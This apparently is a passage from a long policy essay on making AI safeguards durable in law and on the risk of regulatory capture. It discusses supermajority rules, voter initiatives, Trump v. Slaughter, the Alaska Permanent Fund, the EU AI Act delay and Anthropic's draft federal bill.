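A supermajority rule lets a minority block a change, for example by requiring two-thirds of legislators to approve it. It is easy to enact as part of a statute, but then it offers little protection. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law under which an early election usually needed the votes of two-thirds of the House of Commons. Boris Johnson failed three times to get those votes in 2019. Parliament then set an election date through a new law, which needed only a simple majority.

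A safeguard has to be in a document that a simple majority can't change. Alaska's constitution generally requires a three-quarters vote to spend the state's budget reserve. In April 2026 a committee of the state House proposed paying every resident about $3,800, which would have used up nearly half of the $3 billion reserve, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Legislators settled on $1,200, and one of them told the Juneau Independent that a larger payment would have required a three-quarters vote.

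Requiring a supermajority to change a safeguard makes improving it as hard as weakening it, unless the requirement applies only to weakening. It also gives a small group of legislators the power to block changes, which they can trade for favors. An AI company could stop a necessary update by winning over only a quarter or a third of the chamber.

### Voter initiatives

In about half of American states, citizens can collect signatures and put a law directly to the voters. In California, an initiative needs roughly 550,000 signatures for a statute and 875,000 for a constitutional amendment, and sponsors usually pay a company millions of dollars to collect them. The state legislature can't change a law passed this way without another public vote, unless the initiative allows it.

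California's voters passed an initiative to regulate insurance prices in 1988, though insurers spent more than $60 million on the campaign. The initiative let legislators amend it only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes. In 2003, legislators passed an amendment that a large insurer wanted, but a court struck it down because it undermined those purposes.

South Dakota doesn't protect initiatives from repeal by the legislature. In November 2016, its voters approved limits on lobbyists' gifts, new campaign finance rules and an ethics commission. The legislature repealed the whole law less than three months later, and declared an emergency so that voters couldn't force a referendum on the repeal. This is an uncomfortable precedent for structural safeguards, because the legislators were protecting their own sources of money and influence. The United States also has no national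 initiative process, and Congress can override a state law even if voters passed it directly.

### Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress can put a safeguard in the hands of an agency whose leaders the president may not dismiss over a disagreement. This takes an ordinary statute, and it worked for most of a century. For example, a president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

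President Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him six to three and overruled the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him. The majority counted making rules for private companies, judging cases within the agency and suing in court as executive power. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which are now unlikely to survive.

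On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition to justify the same protection.

The ruling also left the FTC with all its powers, which Congress had granted on the understanding that the agency would be independent. The president now controls those powers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take them back. Anyone designing an AI regulator should therefore assume that a future president will run it. A strong regulator that protects the public under one president might serve the next president's friends in the industry.

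According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require an agency to have a minimum number of members before it can act, or require a supermajority vote that needs someone from the other party. Both would restrain a president who wanted to misuse the agency, but not one who wanted it idle. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, fell below its minimum membership in 2025 and could no longer vote on cases. A body that only investigates and reports to Congress might be safer, because it would not exercise executive power over anyone.

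### Treaties

If a treaty requires a safeguard, foreign governments would also object if a country dropped it. Joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate as well as the agreement of other countries. Most treaties let a member leave after giving notice.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has held for almost forty years, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Companies found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and members agreed not to trade in them with countries that stayed out, so leaving would have cost more than complying. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines after deciding in 2025 that they might need the mines against Russia, and they only had to give six months' notice.

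A treaty limiting what AI systems may own would answer Mowshowitz's objection that a country enforcing such a limit alone would lose business. But if governments see AI as a source of military strength, the treaty would be more like the landmine ban than the ozone agreement, because countries would keep to it only until they felt threatened.

### Funds and payments: the Alaska Permanent Fund

Annual payments can make a policy hard to repeal in practice, because the people who receive them have a reason to defend the policy. Alaska has tested this for more than forty years. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. Nearly every resident has received an annual dividend since 1982. A formula in an ordinary statute used to set the amount.

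The principal remains intact, and the fund is now worth more than $80 billion. The dividend has been much less secure. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for it, cutting each payment from more than $2,000 to $1,022, the Juneau Empire reported. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the statute required the full payment and that no governor could veto it.

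The amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", as Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017) explains. The plaintiffs in the case thought this phrase allowed the dividend statute to reserve the money. The court disagreed, because another clause of the constitution forbids setting aside revenue for a special purpose. Voters had exempted deposits into the fund from that clause, but not the spending of its income. The dividend therefore has to compete with schools and roads for money in each year's budget.

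Legislators have since abandoned the formula and set the amount themselves, according to Fortune (2025). The 2025 dividend was $1,000. The 2026 payment was $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, while the formula would have produced about $3,650. Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702* notes that the state House rejected a constitutional amendment in 2024 that would have guaranteed the dividend.

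Alaskans lost about two-thirds of a very popular payment while they still had all their usual leverage. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of them had opposed letting the government spend earnings from the fund that paid for it. This is strong evidence that a payment needs more than popularity to survive. It doesn't show that a powerful industry can take such payments away, because the alternatives were bringing back an income tax or cutting services, which many voters also disliked.

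### Private rights to sue

A law can let anyone it protects sue violators, so that enforcement doesn't depend on an agency's budget or on who runs it. Businesses fight hard against such provisions, and legislators often drop them to pass a bill.

Illinois passed a privacy law in 2008 that required companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans and let individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Texas passed a similar law a year later, but only its attorney general could enforce it, and none brought a case until 2022. The Illinois legislature reduced companies' potential liability in 2024, though, after a ruling that they could owe damages for every scan.

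Federal courts have made private suits easier to escape. In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed companies to use contracts that stop customers from suing as a group, which makes most small claims not worth bringing. In 2021 it ruled that people can't sue in federal court over a violation that did them no concrete harm, even if Congress gave them the right. That would be a serious problem for structural safeguards, because if an AI company exceeded a limit on what its systems may own, everyone might lose a little influence, but hardly anyone could point to a specific injury. State courts can apply looser rules about who may sue.

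### How long laws and constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half last no more than about 19 years. If the risk were the same every year, only about one in six would last 50 years. Constitutions lasted longer when more groups had taken part in writing them and when they were detailed. They also lasted longer when they were fairly easy to amend, since a country that can't amend its constitution may replace it instead.

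These averages somewhat understate how long constitutions last in rich democracies, and a new constitution often copies much of the old one. They also measure only whether the text survived, and a dictatorship can keep an excellent constitution for decades while ignoring it.

Ordinary laws are at risk when the legislature changes. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programmes created since 1971. They found that a programme was more likely to be ended or cut when the party balance in Congress moved away from what it was when the programme was created. A structural safeguard would probably face this danger first, since a swing between parties could happen long before citizens lose their economic importance.

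In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared American reforms that lasted with others that decayed. Congress stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978 and later abolished the agency that had regulated them. Airlines reorganised their networks around the new rules, and soon nobody had both the means and the desire to restore the old ones. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but the committees that had written the loopholes remained and soon began adding new ones. Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts when it removes the institutions that served the old policy and leads people to make investments that depend on the new one.

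*Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a related theory by William Eskridge and John Ferejohn, in which some statutes, such as civil rights laws, become almost as secure as constitutional provisions. A social movement wins the law, and an agency then builds on it until people take it for granted. That process takes decades and requires the movement to stay active, so it would help a safeguard only if AI left people enough time.

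### A public stake in AI companies, enacted three ways

Suppose the largest AI companies are worth $6 trillion and the public takes half of their shares, much as Senator Sanders proposes. Spending 4% of the public's $3 trillion each year would provide $120 billion annually, or about $350 for each of 340 million residents.

The simplest version is a statute under which the Treasury holds the shares. Congress could probably pass it through the budget process, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but a later Congress could sell the shares the same way. The temptation to sell would be strong, because a candidate could offer every resident $8,800 at once instead of $350 a year. The buyers would mostly be people who were already rich, and the public might never be able to afford to buy the shares back.

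A fund that pays dividends would give residents a reason to resist a sale of its shares. If Alaska is a guide, they would defend the fund better than the dividends. Congress could keep the shares but divert a little more of the $120 billion to other uses each year. The fund would also control half the votes at the companies. It's unsettled whether managing investments counts as executive power, but if it does, a president could dismiss the trustees and take control of the AI industry. Giving the fund shares without votes would remove that danger but also any public say in what the companies do.

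A constitutional amendment could forbid selling the shares, require equal payments every year, and let any resident sue for a missed payment. Alaska's amendment protected the principal but did not require equal yearly payments or let residents sue over missed ones. The amendment would also have to specify who votes the shares. AI companies would need to win over only 13 states to block it.

Congress could get some constitutional protection more easily by giving the shares to people individually, because the Constitution already requires the government to pay for property it takes. That protection doesn't cover promised benefits, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right in future Social Security payments. But the shares would need a ban on resale. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply, and a small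 group of businessmen ended up with much of the economy.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess claims for benefits or assist judges. One of them requires that a person be able to oversee such a system and overrule it. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to a structural safeguard, and it was due to apply in August 2026.

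Five weeks before that date, EU governments gave final approval to a law delaying it. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made these changes:

| Part of the AI Act | As enacted in 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply from August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Rules apply from August 2027 | August 2028 |
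| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Machinery | The Act applies directly | Exempt, though the Commission can add AI requirements to machinery law |
| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies called for a two-year pause, which the European Commission did not then accept, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Four months later the Commission itself proposed a delay. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal with lobbying papers from Meta and two trade associations and finds close matches. It also reports that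 the digital industry's annual lobbying spending in Brussels rose from €113 million to €151 million in two years.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, weren't ready. The bodies writing them had indeed missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. But companies have a large role in writing the standards. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from civil society groups, blamed industry for the lateness that industry was using as an argument. Whether or not anyone stalled on purpose, opponents can delay a law if it can't work until they finish a task.

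Industry didn't get everything. The Commission had wanted to drop the rule that companies must register a system in a public database when they decide for themselves that it isn't high-risk. The final law kept a modified version of this requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports that several groups on the centre and right thought the package didn't go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had given in to blackmail. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because most of the high-risk obligations remain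 and companies will face them later.

The EU took more than three years to adopt the Act after the Commission proposed it, and about seven months to weaken it. That counts against the premise that keeping a law takes much less leverage than passing it, especially since EU law is harder to change than most. The Commission has to propose a change, and then both Parliament and a large majority of governments have to agree.

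The parts already in force did better than the parts still to come. Patashnik's findings suggest this was because nobody had yet invested in complying with the high-risk rules as fully as they would once the rules applied, and no job applicant had yet used them to challenge a decision. A long gap between enactment and application gives opponents a second chance to block a law before it has gained defenders.

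*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission used the Act in autumn 2026 to question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Campaigners want it to move on to evaluations and fines if the answers are inadequate. They also point out that it relies heavily on what companies declare about themselves. The high-risk rules could be delayed again if the remaining standards are late, and seven large European technology companies have formed a permanent group to lobby for further deregulation, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

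### Objections to entrenching safeguards

Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation has the right to bind the next, and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years, which is about as long as constitutions typically last. Entrenchment can also preserve terrible decisions. The US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. People writing AI safeguards today know little about the economy those safeguards will govern, so they will make mistakes.

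Entrenching a safeguard restricts later majorities. Legislators can limit that restriction by entrenching people's power to decide and leaving policies open. For example, a rule that only human beings may vote or sit as judges would still let later voters choose any tax rate. Legislators can also require a fresh vote after a fixed period, but if citizens have lost their leverage by then, that vote would make the safeguard easy to repeal. The usual defense of entrenchment is that later majorities may need protection more than freedom, because if people lose their leverage, AI companies may assemble the majority that repeals a safeguard. This defense is weaker because nobody can write a rule that distinguishes such a majority from a genuine one.

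Opponents can use the same devices and have more money to do so. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on a California initiative that let them treat their drivers as contractors rather than employees. The initiative requires a seven-eighths vote of the legislature for most amendments, and California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. AI companies could use an initiative to protect a low tax rate in the same way. Federal preemption would similarly restrict every state's legislature at once. Reformers can't prevent this by avoiding entrenchment themselves, since companies can use it whether or not reformers do. They can support rules that make entrenchment harder for everyone, such as higher thresholds for initiatives that restrict future amendments, but those rules would also make their own safeguards harder to protect.

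The most serious objection is that a legal text does nothing unless someone enforces it. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why constitutions ever restrain people powerful enough to ignore them. Often they don't, as the history of the Fifteenth Amendment shows. It has prohibited racial discrimination in voting since 1870 and has never been repealed. Yet after Louisiana adopted a new constitution in 1898, the number of Black voters on its rolls fell from about 130,000 to about 1,300. The amendment did little for Black voters in most of the South until Congress and federal officials began enforcing it in the 1960s.

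AI could weaken enforcement even if officials remained loyal to the law. A regulator that used a company's AI to inspect the same company might miss violations, and the experiment with causal inference specialists suggests that its staff wouldn't notice the influence. Governments can reduce the risk by using several suppliers, running open models on their own computers, and keeping people who can do the work unaided. Private rights to sue also help because they add enforcers whom no single official controls. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a more drastic possibility in which AI systems enforce a constitution themselves, perhaps indefinitely, but they would also preserve the constitution's mistakes.

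### Comparing the devices

The table rates each device for the United States. The ratings are rough judgements from the cases above.

| Device | Difficulty of enactment | Durability | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Moderate | Low to moderate | Repeal, delay or weak enforcement |
| Constitutional amendment | Very high | High | Hostile judges, officials who don't enforce it |
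| Unamendable clause | Very high | High if the courts stay independent | Replacing the judges |
| Supermajority rule | Low in a statute, very high in the Constitution | The same as the document that contains it | A new law passed by simple majority |
| Voter initiative | Moderate, but only in some states | High where legislators can't amend it alone, otherwise low | A rival initiative or a federal law |
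| Independent agency | Moderate | Low since *Trump v. Slaughter* | Dismissing its leaders or leaving posts empty |
| Treaty | High | High while every member gains from it | Withdrawal after notice |
| Fund with dividends | Moderate as a statute | High for constitutionally protected principal, low for payments | Diverting the income |
| Private right to sue | Moderate to high | Moderate | Contracts that block group claims, limits on who can sue |

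A less durable safeguard can be the better one to pursue if it is easier to enact. Suppose supporters have a 20% chance of passing a statute, and opponents then have a 5% chance of repealing it each year. The chance that it passes and is still in force after 30 years is about 4%. If a constitutional amendment had only a 0.5% chance of being repealed each year, supporters would need at least a 5% chance of getting it ratified to do as well, and few people would put the odds of an amendment on AI that high.

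If citizens lose their leverage after the first ten years and the yearly risk of repeal rises from 5% to 20%, the statute's chance drops to about 0.14%, and an amendment with a one in 600 chance of ratification would be just as good. Someone who accepts the strong version of the closing-window argument should therefore be more willing to attempt the hardest devices. That conclusion assumes that the amendment would stay as safe as before after citizens lost their leverage, and the history of the Fifteenth Amendment gives good reason to doubt it.

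## The risk that early rules serve the leading AI companies

Making a law hard to repeal also makes its mistakes hard to correct. An early AI law may contain many, because few people outside the leading AI companies understand the technology well enough to write one. The companies could use their expertise to weaken the law or to turn it against smaller rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public may instead expose it to regulatory capture. Capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI.

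Lawmakers could respond to this risk by waiting until people outside the companies know more. Waiting helps only if those outsiders gain knowledge at least as fast as the companies gain influence over lawmaking.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. A government can help an industry by paying it, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler expected companies to prefer barriers to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

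Some of Stigler's statistical evidence came from limits on the weight of lorries in the early 1930s. States with shorter average railway journeys, where lorries took the most business from the railways, set stricter limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, mention another possible explanation. Railway journeys may be longer in thinly populated states, where a heavy lorry also endangers fewer people.

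Some later events did not fit Stigler's theory. In the 1970s Congress passed laws on pollution, worker safety and consumer products that industries had fought, and then deregulated airlines and trucking over the objections of the companies that Stigler thought regulation served. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a revision by Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student. In Peltzman's account, industries often resist a new regulator, but once they have one, they usually play a large part in what it does. If AI follows this pattern, a fight over whether to regulate will be followed by a quieter and longer one over how the rules work in practice.

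### Who knows enough to write the rules

A regulator needs to know what a model can do before deciding which safety tests it must pass, and the company that built the model knows the most about that. The company can tilt the rules in its favor without lying, by recommending tests that its models already pass or describing a cheap precaution as the industry standard.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on regulators who need specialised information from business. These regulators may make decisions that favour the industry even when they are trying to serve the public. They may still be doing the best job possible, because the result may be better than a ban or no regulation. Moss and Carpenter also describe "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's worldview and sincerely believe that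 what helps the industry helps everyone.

Staff who move between companies and government bring both knowledge and personal connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, examined whether clients pay lobbyists for their knowledge or their connections. It found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying largely for the connection to the senator.

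Some officials have moved between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Michael Kratsios went from the AI company Scale AI to run the White House science office. Neither move proves favouritism, because a government short of AI specialists has to hire them from outside and can't stop them leaving.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence on American policy. The table shows the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

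| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems get attention) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what outsiders learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Most of these channels depend more on knowledge and prestige than on money, which fits a young industry that officials were still trying to understand. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The counts measure only what 17 people thought worth mentioning, so they can't show how well any channel works. The study predates the AI super PACs, so a repeat today would probably rank money higher.

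### Compliance costs and small rivals

A rule can help the leading companies even if they didn't ask for it. Suppose safety plans, audits and legal advice cost any AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. Peltzman saw the same pattern in drug approval, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones, and in the 2010 US banking rules, after which many small banks closed.

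Some of the best evidence from the technology industry concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained most. Both effects had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

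The effect on apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have survived only by misusing personal data, so losing them isn't necessarily bad. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can predict which new apps will become important.

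The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, whereas American AI safety laws have mostly exempted small developers. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects start-ups, but in the example, a company just above the threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, a hundred times the share its biggest competitor pays. Such a company is also the kind of challenger that the leading companies have most reason to fear. Legislators could make the increase less abrupt by phasing in duties as revenue grows.

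Small companies also do better in politics than their size would suggest. Stigler found that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%. Small AI developers may likewise fare better in a legislature where many members have start-ups in their districts than they do in the market.

### How much proof a charge of capture needs

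Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people often infer capture far too easily from a rule benefiting somebody. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should explain what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly cause it.

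Some famous examples of regulatory capture are not supported by the evidence. In 1927 American regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to radio stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence for later writers' assumption that existing broadcasters had arranged this to keep competitors out. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

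Carpenter and Moss are also wary of an often-quoted 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the railway regulator. Olney argued that the older such a commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss object that this was one man's prediction and doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

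Their conclusion to the book separates weak capture from strong capture. If a rule has benefits *B* and costs *K*, and capture reduces its value by *C*, then capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < η

where η is the net benefit a policy must bring to be worth having. A weakly captured rule is worse than it could have been but still worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

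Federal preemption of state laws can turn weak capture into strong capture. Suppose a federal AI law would be worth 7 to the public, but capture reduces that to 3. This is weak capture, since the law is still better than nothing. If the law also overrides state laws worth 5, the capture becomes strong, because the public would be better off without the federal law.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reached a similar verdict on the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released in June 2026. He called it the best federal framework for advanced AI anyone had proposed, but thought it would do net harm as written because it overrode so many state laws. His objection doesn't depend on who influenced the draft, so a law can leave the public worse off in this way even without capture.

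### OpenAI's call for licences

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that the government create an agency to license AI systems above a certain scale of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet safety standards. Altman wanted to spare smaller companies, but critics suspected that OpenAI, then the clear leader, hoped to keep rivals out. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk.

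OpenAI then moved away from licensing. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a powerful model would be disastrous.

This history doesn't fit the theory of entry barriers well. OpenAI faced serious competition from many more companies in 2025 than in 2023, so a barrier should have become more attractive. Chinese competition may explain part of the change, since an American licensing requirement wouldn't stop a Chinese company and might slow OpenAI down. Altman may also have meant what he said in 2023 and changed his mind. Congress never created the agency, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard there was no policy to capture.

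OpenAI's later position is more typical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. Moss and Carpenter think that industry pressure to reduce regulation, which they call corrosive capture, is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Groups representing the AI industry opposed the draft Great American AI Act, as did labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The industry groups' opposition suggests that they did not expect the draft to benefit the industry.

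### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic has asked for regulation more consistently than OpenAI. In June 2026 it told Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

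The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and have 72 hours to warn the department of an imminent danger. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

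Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their June draft and introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators under Anthropic's bill could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He does think some parts of Anthropic's bill, such as its security requirements and its treatment of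 AI that automates AI research, improve on the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer reply, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to leave the states a larger role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. The risk thresholds came from California law, and Cimino agreed it was probably time to revisit them. Cimino also argued that the power to block models is large enough to need protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody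 ever does.

Mowshowitz answered that weighing harms in court works for ordinary dangers such as unsafe workplaces, but not for irreversible mistakes. He would let the government block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the fact that Anthropic drafted a bill and took it to legislators is clear evidence of action. Its intent is harder to establish. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already cut off its models, but a company in that position might want courts involved even if it cared only about safety. The bill also hasn't become law, so it hasn't changed policy. It is best described as an attempt at influence that could become capture.

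If the proposal did serve the leading companies, it would do so through corrosive capture, in which industry influence weakens regulation. It would keep few competitors out, because its audits would be cheap and its standard for blocking a model would be hard to meet. Under the closing-window argument, the greater danger is that Congress might pass something like it and consider the matter settled.

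Anthropic's leaders continue to ask for regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a letter in which Amodei again asked the government to apply his proposals to every leading AI company, and reports that they have been received coolly elsewhere. Competitors would react that way whether the proposals favoured Anthropic or were simply expensive for everyone.

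### Whether waiting makes capture worse

Delaying legislation wouldn't keep the market open. A few companies came to lead AI while the United States had no general federal law on AI safety, because training the best models takes enormous amounts of computing power and money. Without a law, decisions are also left to officials' discretion. Mowshowitz notes that the government can already block a model in practice, as it did with one of Anthropic's, but without a proper procedure. This favors companies with connections in the White House, which small companies rarely have.

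Recent AI bills mostly suggest that the industry's influence over the text of AI laws does not grow with time, although its lobbying budgets suggest that it does. California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Obernolte-Trahan draft, from the following June, included independent verification of AI companies. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* explains that California later passed a law requiring the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Even Anthropic's draft, which its critics considered weak, included the outside evaluations that SB 53 had left out.

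So delay seems to have reduced the industry's influence over bills between 2025 and 2026, although its spending rose. But that period was short, and a series of alarming incidents during it made the public care more about AI. If attention fades, the industry may recover its influence. Better knowledge may not limit that influence much either. Scientists had understood the harm from smoking for decades before the tobacco law of 2009, yet the market leader still helped negotiate the bill.

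Capture may also depend on a regulator's age, as Olney predicted, rather than on how early a legislature creates it. By 2037, a regulator founded in 2027 would have had ten years of close contact with AI companies. One founded in 2037 would have no such history but would face much richer companies. Peltzman's revision suggests that industries do best after a regulator exists, which makes the early regulator look worse. But by 2037 the industry may be strong enough to stop a legislature from creating one.

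Suppose capture would reduce the value of a law passed today from an ideal 10 to 5, but in five years outsiders would know enough to limit the damage, and the law would be worth 7.5. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of passing the law in five years is more than two-thirds (5/7.5) of the chance today. The threshold would be higher if we also counted the harm of five years without protection. The strong version of the closing-window argument therefore supports passing a law now, even with a good deal of capture. Someone who thinks public leverage is still growing has a good reason to wait.

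Whether to wait also depends on the kind of law. Writing a standard for testing dangerous capabilities takes detailed technical knowledge, the area where the companies have the greatest advantage and outsiders can learn the most by waiting. Writing a rule that judges must be human or a limit on political donations takes much less expertise. The companies can still spend money to oppose such rules, and they will have more to spend each year if they keep growing. The risk of capture is therefore a better argument against hurrying technical standards than against hurrying structural safeguards such as these.

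Public ownership of AI companies is an exception, because the safeguard itself could cause capture. If the public owned half the shares in today's leading companies, every resident's dividend would depend on those companies' profits. A government that helped a new competitor or tightened a safety rule would cut its own voters' income. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would reduce this conflict, but it would give people a smaller share of the gains from AI.

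### Evaluators, disclosure and review dates

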